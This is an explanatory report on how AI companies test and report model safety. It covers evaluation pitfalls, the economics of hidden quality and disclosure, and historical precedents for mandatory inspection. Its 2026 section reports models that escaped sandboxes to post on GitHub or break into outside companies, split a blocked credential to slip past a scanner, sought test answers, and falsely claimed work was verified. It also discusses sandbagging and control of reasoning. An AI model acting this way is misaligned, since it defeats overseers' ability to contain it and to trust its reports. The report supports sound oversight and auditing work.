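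A high score is better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model can hardly do well on a difficult task without the ability, unless it has seen the answers or cheats. But a model that has the ability can still do badly because it runs out of time, has poor tools or instructions, or refuses to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on one test of practical laboratory knowledge. Mowshowitz thought refusals were the main obstacle. After correction for refusals, both GPT-5.5 and Terra, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, scored above the expert mark. Refusals are desirable in a product, but someone who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards may get the knowledge anyway.

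Failing to find a danger is most informative when the testers have tried hard. To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal of computing power and had it attack a set of widely used, well-defended programs. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against the programs' standard configurations. This is much stronger evidence than a single short attempt would be, though a better set-up might still have succeeded.

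### When a model recognises the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, because test scenarios are often tidier than real work and some contain traces of the system that will grade the answer. It may then behave better in a test of its conduct than it would with a customer. In a test of a dangerous ability, it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The company can report both results accurately and still be wrong about how the model will act after release.

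Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the same report, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This makes the finding of no sandbagging less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model hid anything.

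Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and tried to get them from the computers running the evaluation. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, explain that the models were looking for the answers to their test. If no one had noticed, OpenAI could have published a good score that measured something other than the skill being tested.

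### From a score to a conclusion

Dyno graded the RNA results with the rubric it uses for people. For the predictions, it compared the model's ranking of the sequences with the true ranking, using a statistic called Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of sequences, and d is the gap between a sequence's predicted rank and its true rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Suppose there are four sequences and the model swaps the best two. Each of those two is then one place off, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Swapping the worst two also gives 0.8, although the first mistake matters far more to a designer who wants the most potent sequence.

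Anthropic found that its recent models differed more clearly in how well they ranked the top 5% of sequences, and in the median quality of their designs. It also began reporting these measures, but kept the original ones for its thresholds so that readers could compare cards. A company that changed measures without explanation could make a worrying rise look like a plateau.

Small technical changes to a test can also change which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a multiple-choice test that includes images. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic published both sets of scores and does not consider the differences meaningful. That seems right, since all four scores are far above the human experts' average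 of 0.221, but a reader who saw only one set might have concluded that one model was more dangerous than the other.

Anthropic set two thresholds for the RNA test. A model passes the first if its average over eight attempts beats the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second if its average beats the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold for both prediction and design. Anthropic does not report that it passed the second, though one attempt at prediction beat the best human. Whether the average or the best attempt matters more depends on the threat. A team with a laboratory, for example, could try the designs from all eight attempts and keep the best.

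A model can pass a mark without reaching CB-2. Mythos 5.1 also passed the mark on a second Dyno test, in which it had to predict whether altered virus shells would assemble properly. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, because experts found its original ideas weak, its strategic judgement poor and its technical estimates unreliable.

The human evidence was mixed. Of three chemists, two rated the model's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered disease, each working with an expert in using language models. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the other biologists' plans. This could mean the model was already substituting for scarce expertise. Anthropic emphasised that the specialists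 kept a modest edge because they spotted technical problems the model had missed. Both readings are defensible, and with so few people, the results might have differed with other participants. In June, Anthropic had described the same decision about Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

The card for Mythos 5.2 in November reported similar results. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the CB-2 threshold, but was not convinced that this method would give warning before a model crossed it. If each card reports only a modest gain over the last model, the gains could add up to a dangerous ability without the lab judging any one of them decisive.

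OpenAI also has to interpret its own thresholds. In an update before the release of its Astra model, OpenAI gave one definition of Critical as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition gives no number, so OpenAI must decide how many systems count as "many". For the biology tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that none of the three results exceeded its "indicative thresholds".

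Editing comes last, often close to a release. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by METR. METR (2026) explains that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary gives METR's view of an early snapshot as of 23 September. By the time the card appeared on 9 November, METR had published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information. The summary directs readers to that assessment, but someone who read only the conclusions could mistake METR's earlier view for its current one.

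### Errors, omissions and false statements

Published results can contain honest mistakes. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected the model name on several charts and the effort setting at which a model had done best on one test. In April, it had removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. The cards include dated lists of corrections, which let readers see what changed.

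Selective reporting is harder to detect, because every sentence in the document may be true. A company can leave out a test, a model version or a bad run, and publishing only the best of several runs would make its results look better by chance alone. Some omissions are disclosed, as in the chart of RNA results, where the caption states that attempts below the median human are left out. Only someone with a full list of what the company ran can find an undisclosed omission.

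A company may also make a statement it knows to be false. Proving this usually takes the original records and evidence of what people knew. For example, Google gave the Midas Project two different explanations of its Deep Think tests, and outsiders could not tell whether the first was a lie or a misunderstanding.

This distinction is less clear now that AI models increasingly do research work themselves. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a case from internal use in which Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had simply been given the expected answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 often presents guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. A company that relies on such a model to prepare a safety report could publish a false statement in good faith.

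### What companies have good reason to withhold

Some gaps in the reports are justified. A full account of how a model helped plan a biological attack, or a precise description of a filter's weak points, might help an attacker. Publishing test questions can ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Examples from real use may reveal customers' private information. In its account of Sol's misbehaviour, OpenAI used labels such as "remote virtual machine 1", which protect the user without hiding what the model did.

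Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic removed many of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research from the public version of its August risk report, calling them sensitive. Competitors would want these measures, but readers also need them to judge whether the company has crossed its threshold for automated research. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential, but note that public documents rarely let readers tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

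A company can often say more about a test without revealing sensitive details. It can publish one sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. It can also let a qualified outsider see the withheld material and confirm what it contains. Under the STREAM reporting standard, set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a company can earn credit for a detail it leaves out for security reasons if an outsider confirms it.

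### What researchers found in the documents

In 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti noted in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that some companies had released no report for their flagship models, or had included too little about biological and chemical tests to assess. The leading labs now publish more promptly. Anthropic published its report on Mythos 5.2 on the day of release, and OpenAI published one on GPT-5.6 while only customers approved by the White House could use the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers all three models in the family. But a report published at release may still come long after the company's own staff began using the model.

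Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard whose 28 criteria include how the company built the test, which version it used, how it elicited the model's abilities and how humans did. Not all the criteria apply to every test. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, but no single test met more than 11. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria. The best in OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20, and the best in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

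Results on the virology test VCT show how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped create the test, later required the models to find every correct answer. On that version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a real gain in ability that the easier format had missed. OpenAI was not concealing the gain, because it had disclosed the format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

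Three reports are a small sample, and McCaslin also led the work that proposed STREAM. The reports came out before the standard, so they could not have followed it. Anthropic's account of the RNA test would probably do better, since it gives the number of attempts, the time and tokens allowed, and the results from a group of people it describes. But it omits the exact prompt and does not state what result would have changed the CB-2 decision.

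*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the data and computing power behind their models to the effects of those models on society. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies often published evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

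The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and the list of companies, and had to gather information on six companies themselves. In 2024 all the companies had submitted reports, and much of that year's rise came from information the companies disclosed for the index. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The index measures openness, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are less dangerous than Anthropic's.

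*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It graded the detail they gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a full account. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting averaged 2.64.

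This gap comes partly from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study of bias contained plenty about bias, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good its tests are, and the comparison leaves out biological weapons and similar dangers. It therefore can't show that outsiders report dangerous-capability tests better than the labs do.

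Changes within individual companies are more informative. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies worried about looking bad "just don't report anything". Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect the business or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are direct evidence that some omissions have nothing to do with security or privacy.

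Outside testers can fill some of these gaps if they are free to publish. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* thanks OpenAI for access and reports that Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%.

### What the tests missed in 2026

Better reporting would not solve everything, because a company can describe its tests fully and honestly even when those tests miss the danger. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that when its staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods, the model did things that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access to the model.

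In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public project it was working on asked contributors to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then got out and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. Each step could look harmless by itself, and tests built for short tasks were poorly suited to catching the whole sequence.

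OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but it did not say how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught, so readers cannot verify the size of the improvement.

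The break-in at Hugging Face became public at about the same time. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand and had breached a second company. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

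After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, a contractor had put the test environment online by mistake, and the models stole data in one break-in and planted malware in another. Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time, so any system card it published in the meantime could have omitted the break-ins without dishonesty. The danger also arose during testing, before a model's system card would normally exist. In its September system card, Anthropic gave the recent incidents as the reason for its worse misalignment rating.

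Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs' published evaluations may not have represented how the models were used. He thought running models internally with safeguards off might have contributed to some of the incidents, though he did not name one. He also said the AI tools investigators used to go through the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". If so, a company that wants to report everything may still miss some of it.

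Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification. Their argument is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack and Hugging Face disclosed it. But a victim can report an attack only if it knows about it. Nobody detected the break-ins by Anthropic's models when they happened, and Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution would have found them if Anthropic had kept quiet.

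## Why a reader cannot tell a sound report from a weak one

A careful company and a careless one can publish safety reports that look much the same. Both can list the dangers they tested for, print a table of scores and conclude that the risk is low. The companies differ in ways the reader never sees, such as how hard their testers tried and which runs they left out. Economists have studied markets where sellers know more than buyers since 1970. Their models help explain when a buyer can trust a seller's account, and why a careful seller may have trouble proving that it is careful.

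### Lemons

The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, and the buyer usually doesn't. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this difference alone can ruin a market. Lecture notes by Autor (2004), *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, give a numerical example. Buyers value a good car at $2,000 and a bad one, a lemon, at $1,000. Owners will sell a good car for $1,600 and a lemon for $800. If everyone could tell the cars apart, every car would sell, and buyers and sellers would both gain.

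Now suppose that half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell which. A buyer will pay at most the average value, $1,500. Owners of good cars want $1,600, so they don't sell. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000 or less. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would pay $2,000 for a car they knew was good. With these numbers, good cars stay on the market only if lemons make up at most 40% of the cars.

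In Akerlof's own version, quality varies smoothly and the market disappears. Buyers value any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price p, owners sell only if their car is worth less than p to them, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and ¾p to a buyer. That is less than the price at any p, so nobody buys. Akerlof therefore counted the honest trade that never happens as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

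The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. Suppose customers would pay $110 for a model they knew was carefully tested and $60 for one they knew was not. Serving a customer costs the careful lab $90, because testing and safeguards are expensive, and the careless lab $50. If half the labs are careful and all the reports look alike, customers will pay $85. The careful lab then loses $5 on each customer, and the careless one makes $35. Unlike the owner of a used car, though, a lab can change the quality of what it sells, so instead of leaving the market it can cut back its testing and publish much the same report.

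The real market is less bleak than this, because customers choose a model largely for what it can do, which they can compare for themselves. A careful lab with an excellent model can still charge a good price. Anthropic, for example, came top of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and careless rivals have not driven it out of business. But customers are paying for the model's ability, so testing depends on the company choosing to spend some of that money on it. When time or money runs short, cuts to testing are the ones customers are least likely to notice.

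### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Buyers of some goods and services may never learn whether they got what they needed, whereas the buyer of a used car eventually finds out how good it is. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) called these "credence goods". Car repair is typical, because a motorist whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new part or only an adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That gap is what one would expect if patients who know medicine turn down operations they don't need, though doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways.

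Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish doing too little work, doing unnecessary work, and charging for work never done. A lab could do too little testing, or describe its testing as more thorough than it was. Too little testing is harder to notice than too little work on a car, which usually still won't start. Years can pass before anyone tries to misuse a model that nobody tested properly, and if no one ever does, the careless lab's record will look as good as the careful lab's.

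Competition can still keep experts honest in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, but only under certain conditions. One is that customers can verify what work the expert did, or that the law makes the expert pay for doing too little. Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote the common advice to motorists to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. The equivalent for an AI model would be a complete log of the test runs, which customers don't get. Legal liability is a weaker substitute here than in car repair, because it may be impossible to trace a harm to a particular model, and the damage could be more than the company can pay.

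### Why silence ought to give a company away

A strong objection to this is that if customers value safety, a company with good results has good reason to prove them, which makes its rivals' silence look suspicious. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both work out the logic behind this argument.

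Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent, but it can't lie.

1. If every company is silent, readers assume the average, 50. Any company above 50 gains by publishing its score.
2. Once those companies have published, the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, and readers assume 25. Any company above 25 now gains by publishing.
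3. Readers then assume 12.5 for the rest, then 6.25, and so on, until only a company scoring 0 has nothing to gain.

When readers treat silence as the worst possible news, almost nobody stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. In Grossman's example, a seller has apples in closed boxes. If he promises "at least six apples", buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have promised seven. The argument holds even for a seller with no competitors, as long as the buyers are sensible.

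If AI safety reports worked this way, nobody would need to compel disclosure. The argument may partly explain why the leading labs began publishing long reports before any law required them to. But it depends on several conditions that AI reports meet poorly.

A reader can infer a bad result from a company's silence only if publishing does the company little harm. If publishing is as bad for a company as losing 10 points, a company scoring 20 ends up with 10, which is also the average score of the companies below it. Every company under 20 therefore stays silent. For a lab, the harm might be that a rival learns its methods or an attacker learns where its filters are weak. This harm differs from test to test, so a reader who finds a result missing can't tell whether the company was hiding a bad result or had a good reason to keep quiet.

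Readers also have to be able to verify what a company states. Grossman's example of a verifiable claim was the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check on a scale. He contrasted it with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because it is unclear what "best" means. A score on a public benchmark is something like the diamond's weight, while the conclusion that a model poses low risk is more like the doctor's claim. Grossman suggested that a warranty might serve instead where buyers can't verify quality. They can't judge how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down, and a seller who refuses to guarantee it reveals that its quality is poor. A lab could offer such a guarantee against lost service or faulty code, but it could hardly offer one against an epidemic.

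The hardest condition to meet is that buyers can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", as Milgrom's basic model assumes. Milgrom recognised that this was extreme. In a second version, buyers can take in only some of the facts, and the seller shows them the most favourable ones. If a lab ran ten tests and readers will absorb three, it features the best three. Sensible readers assume that the other seven results were no better than the worst of those three, but only if they know that there were ten. Milgrom suggested that others study the case where buyers can't verify how many facts the seller has, which is the normal case for AI reports.

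### Whether people distrust silence

Unravelling also requires readers to assume the worst about a company that says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender learned a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps the lowest, and receivers should guess the lowest number when a sender stays silent.

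Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when the sender was silent. On average, senders accurately predicted this, so hiding low numbers was a sensible strategy. Writing about an earlier version of the work on the economics site VoxEU, the researchers said receivers made these mistakes because they failed to anticipate what senders would hide and found it hard to work out what silence implied.

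Receivers improved when they learned the true number after each round, though the researchers thought such feedback would be too expensive in most real markets. Readers of AI safety reports can't get it at all, because nobody can tell them afterwards what the true risk was. A company's purchasing department may well be more suspicious than a player in a laboratory game. But the receivers had an easier task than someone reading a system card, because they knew the sender had a number to report. A reader who notices that a test is missing may not know whether the company ever ran it.

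Unravelling depends on people judging each company separately, trusting those that disclose and marking down those that don't. Most people in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about the industry as a whole, and somebody who distrusts every lab equally gives none of them a reason to publish more.

### One pass, or the best of three

A reader who doesn't know how many times a company ran a test can badly misjudge the result. The numbers here are invented, but the method is general. Suppose one release in five has a serious flaw. The test catches a flaw 70% of the time, so a flawed model passes 30% of the time. It raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models, so a sound model passes 90% of the time.

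Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model has a flaw once it has passed:

P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(pass)

The top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, the chance that a model is flawed and passes. The bottom is the chance that any model passes, which adds that 0.06 to the 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from sound models, for a total of 0.78. The answer is 0.06 / 0.78, or about 7.7%. Out of 1,000 releases, 780 pass and 60 of those have a flaw. An honest pass cuts the risk of a flaw from 20% to less than 8%, so the test is well worth running.

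Now suppose that the company may run three independent versions of the test and report a pass if the model passes any of them. A flawed model fails all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so it gets at least one pass 65.7% of the time. A sound model gets at least one pass 99.9% of the time. The calculation becomes:

P(flaw | reported pass) = (0.657 × 0.2) / (0.657 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.8) = 0.1314 / 0.9306 ≈ 14.1%

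The reported pass now lowers the risk only from 20% to about 14%. With ten versions to choose from, a pass would lower the risk only to about 19.5%, and the report would be almost useless. The sentence "the model passed our test" would be true in every case, but a reader who assumed it described a single honest run would put the risk at 7.7%.

An auditor who sees all three runs can do much better, because the results mean very different things:

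| Results of the three runs | Share of all releases | Chance of a flaw | What the company can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 58.9% | 0.9% | Pass |
| Two passes, one failure | 23.2% | 16.3% | Pass |
| One pass, two failures | 11.0% | 80.3% | Pass |
| Three failures | 6.9% | 98.8% | Fail |

The company's report does not distinguish between the top three rows. About one release in nine falls in the third row, where the company can truthfully report a pass for a model that probably has a serious flaw. The auditor can identify those models, and can also confirm when a model passed all three times, in which case the risk of a serious flaw is below 1%. A careful company therefore gains from having someone check the full record, because readers otherwise have no reason to trust its report more than a lucky rival's.

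Real tests are not independent in this way, because a flaw that escapes one version will often escape a similar version for the same reason. The company then has less room to pick a lucky result, but the auditor also learns less from repeating the test. If the three versions always agreed, three passes would give no more information than one, and the risk would be 7.7% again.

Seeing every run also doesn't fix a badly chosen test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* uses the example of a prosecutor who must by law report everything an investigation finds. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the chance reaches 50%. Suppose the prosecutor can choose an investigation that, out of 100 such defendants, would implicate all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those implicated are guilty, so the judge convicts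 all 60, twice as many as are guilty, even though the prosecutor has hidden nothing. A lab that designs its own tests has a similar freedom, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria as well as check the company's.

### What each reader can check

People who read these reports differ in what they can find out and in what they can make a company do.

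| Reader | Can observe | Can test | Can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Published reports; the product's refusals and mistakes | Ordinary questions | Very little, apart from switching to a rival |
| Business buyer | The same, plus anything its contract entitles it to see | The product on its own work; public benchmarks | Contract terms, or an audit if it is a large enough customer |
| Government | The same, plus whatever the law obliges companies to submit | Models that companies provide, if it has the specialists | Records and answers, where a law gives it the power |

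By using a chatbot, consumers can learn quite a lot about whether it is useful or makes things up, but not whether the same model could help a trained biologist make a weapon, or how the company's staff use it with the safeguards off. They also have little personal reason to find out, because the victims of an attack might never have used the product. So even someone who could check a company's safety claims might not pay more for a safer model.

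A business has more expertise and more bargaining power. It can try several models on its own documents and learn more about how they handle that work than it would from any system card. But Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the AI company adjusts the model or the software around it, and a buyer's own results can go out of date in the same way. A statement that outsiders tested the model is also hard to judge, because companies usually give outsiders non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. The buyer often can't tell whether the outsiders had full access for a month or an ordinary account for a week.

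Large customers could demand audits, as Brundage suggests, but they would do so mostly to protect themselves. A bank has good reason to insist on evidence that a model won't leak its clients' data, but much less reason to pay for evidence about biological weapons, since it would bear only a small share of the harm from an attack.

Governments have reason to care about harm to people who never bought the product, and they can force companies to answer where a legislature has given them that power. Using the power well takes specialists, whom the labs are also trying to hire. An individual legislator has much less power, as Casar found when Anthropic left some of his questions unanswered. Government testers also depend on the company to give them the version of the model without its safeguards.

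The best-informed readers work for the companies. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier labs, who he said "know where the bodies are buried". His remark suggests that some insiders think outsiders should see more, though it is not evidence against any particular report.

### Whether reputation is enough

Many trades manage without auditors because sellers want customers to come back. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies for lemons, since disappointed customers can punish a brand by not buying from it again. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) developed this idea into a model. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the model as one in which customers pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, and sellers keep quality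 high to avoid losing those future profits.

Cheating pays if it saves a company more than the profit it would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose that skipping a round of tests saves a lab $10 million, and that the lab would lose $200 million in future profits if customers found out. Skipping the tests is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 5%. The chance is far higher for everyday faults, because customers soon notice a model that deletes their files or invents legal cases. Concern for their reputation probably does more than any audit to make companies fix these faults.

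Concern for its reputation gives a lab less reason to test for rare harms. If skipped tests would come to light in only one release in a hundred, a $200 million loss becomes an expected loss of $2 million, and the lab saves money by skipping them. A catastrophe would cost the company far more than $200 million and might put it out of business. A company worth $500 billion that faces a 1% chance of ruin stands to lose $5 billion on average, which would justify a great deal of testing. But it can't lose more than the $500 billion. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the company would bear at most a twentieth of the loss, and less on average if investigators might never connect the damage to its model. Reputation also matters less to a company that cares more about reaching some goal before its rivals than about next year's sales.

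Customers learn very little from a clean record. If a careful lab has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 1% chance, the careful lab will get through ten years without a disaster 99% of the time, and the careless lab about 90% of the time. A customer who initially thought a lab was equally likely to be either would, after ten clean years, be only 52% confident that it was the careful one. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so no single model will build up a record that long.

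Near misses are much more common than disasters, and customers could learn more from them. The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage but revealed a good deal about how OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests. But customers mostly hear about near misses from the company responsible. If they leave a lab because it disclosed one, they reward any rival that hid a similar incident. Customers can penalize the right companies only if near misses become public whether or not the company reports them.

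## How disasters led other industries to compulsory outside checks

In several industries, disasters that nobody could hide, such as steamboat boiler explosions, led to outside checks that customers had never managed to get for themselves. People who want AI companies audited often point to this history. Brundage and colleagues write that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* cites tainted meat, poisonous medicine and burning buildings, and concludes that "industries cannot usually grade themselves when public safety is at stake". Forum AI's business is evaluating AI models, so it would gain if outside checks became compulsory.

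Five well-known cases support part of that conclusion. But one of the compulsory checks had no measurable effect, and most companies had adopted another before the law required it.

### Steamboat boilers

Before 1838, the owner and crew of an American steamboat decided whether its boiler was safe. Some engineers had trained for only three months, and experts disagreed about why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths across the country between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and in July Congress passed the first federal safety law.

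The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and to post the certificate publicly. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, who could have no financial interest in making boilers or engines. The inspections were compulsory and formally independent, but the owner paid the inspector $5 for each one, the inspector had no other income from the job, and the law did not say what he had to test. Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as cursory or fraudulent. Even a careful inspector could learn little from looking at a boiler, because a weak one can look sound.

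In August 1852 the U.S. Congress corrected both faults. It gave inspectors of passenger steamers a government salary of $200 to $2,000 a year, depending on the district. Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspection, but under the Act owners still paid $20 to $35 a year to the customs collector. More importantly, an inspector's income no longer depended on the owner. An inspector who took any other payment lost his post and could go to prison.

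The Act also required a yearly test in which the inspector had water pumped into the boiler until the pressure was well above what the boiler would face in use. High-pressure boilers had to withstand one and a half times their working pressure, so a boiler meant to run at 100 pounds per square inch was tested at 150. If a boat failed, the inspectors had to give their reasons in writing, and the owner could not try a different board until he had dealt with their objections. No such rule stops an AI company from running a test three times and reporting the best result.

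The 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions, but the 1852 law did. Langlois and colleagues measured explosions per person-mile (one person carried one mile) on the western rivers. They projected from the earlier trend that there would be 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 3.7 and an actual rate of 2.2.

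Steamboats had been getting safer long before that. The same data imply 17 explosions on the western rivers in 1825–29 and 68 in 1847–51, but travel grew so much that the rate per person-mile fell by more than three-quarters. The public saw four times as many explosions and could not easily tell that each journey had become safer. Part of the improvement came from better equipment, such as pumps that kept water in the boiler while a boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened. The government had also paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, which its researchers studied partly by blowing some up in a quarry.

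Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the inspections. Their own estimates for 1853 make that hard to accept for the years just after the law. But safer pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time, and no statistical model can cleanly separate their effect from the law's. When the researchers treated the law as if it had started in 1854 or 1856, they still found a drop, though a less clear one.

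### Medicines

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without first testing whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded products, and government chemists looked for violations among goods already on sale.

In the summer of 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients with streptococcal infections had taken safely as a tablet or powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. Massengill could truthfully have reported that the product passed every test, because it had not tested for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children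 with sore throats.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Its only legal ground for seizing them was that the word "elixir" on the label implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no case.

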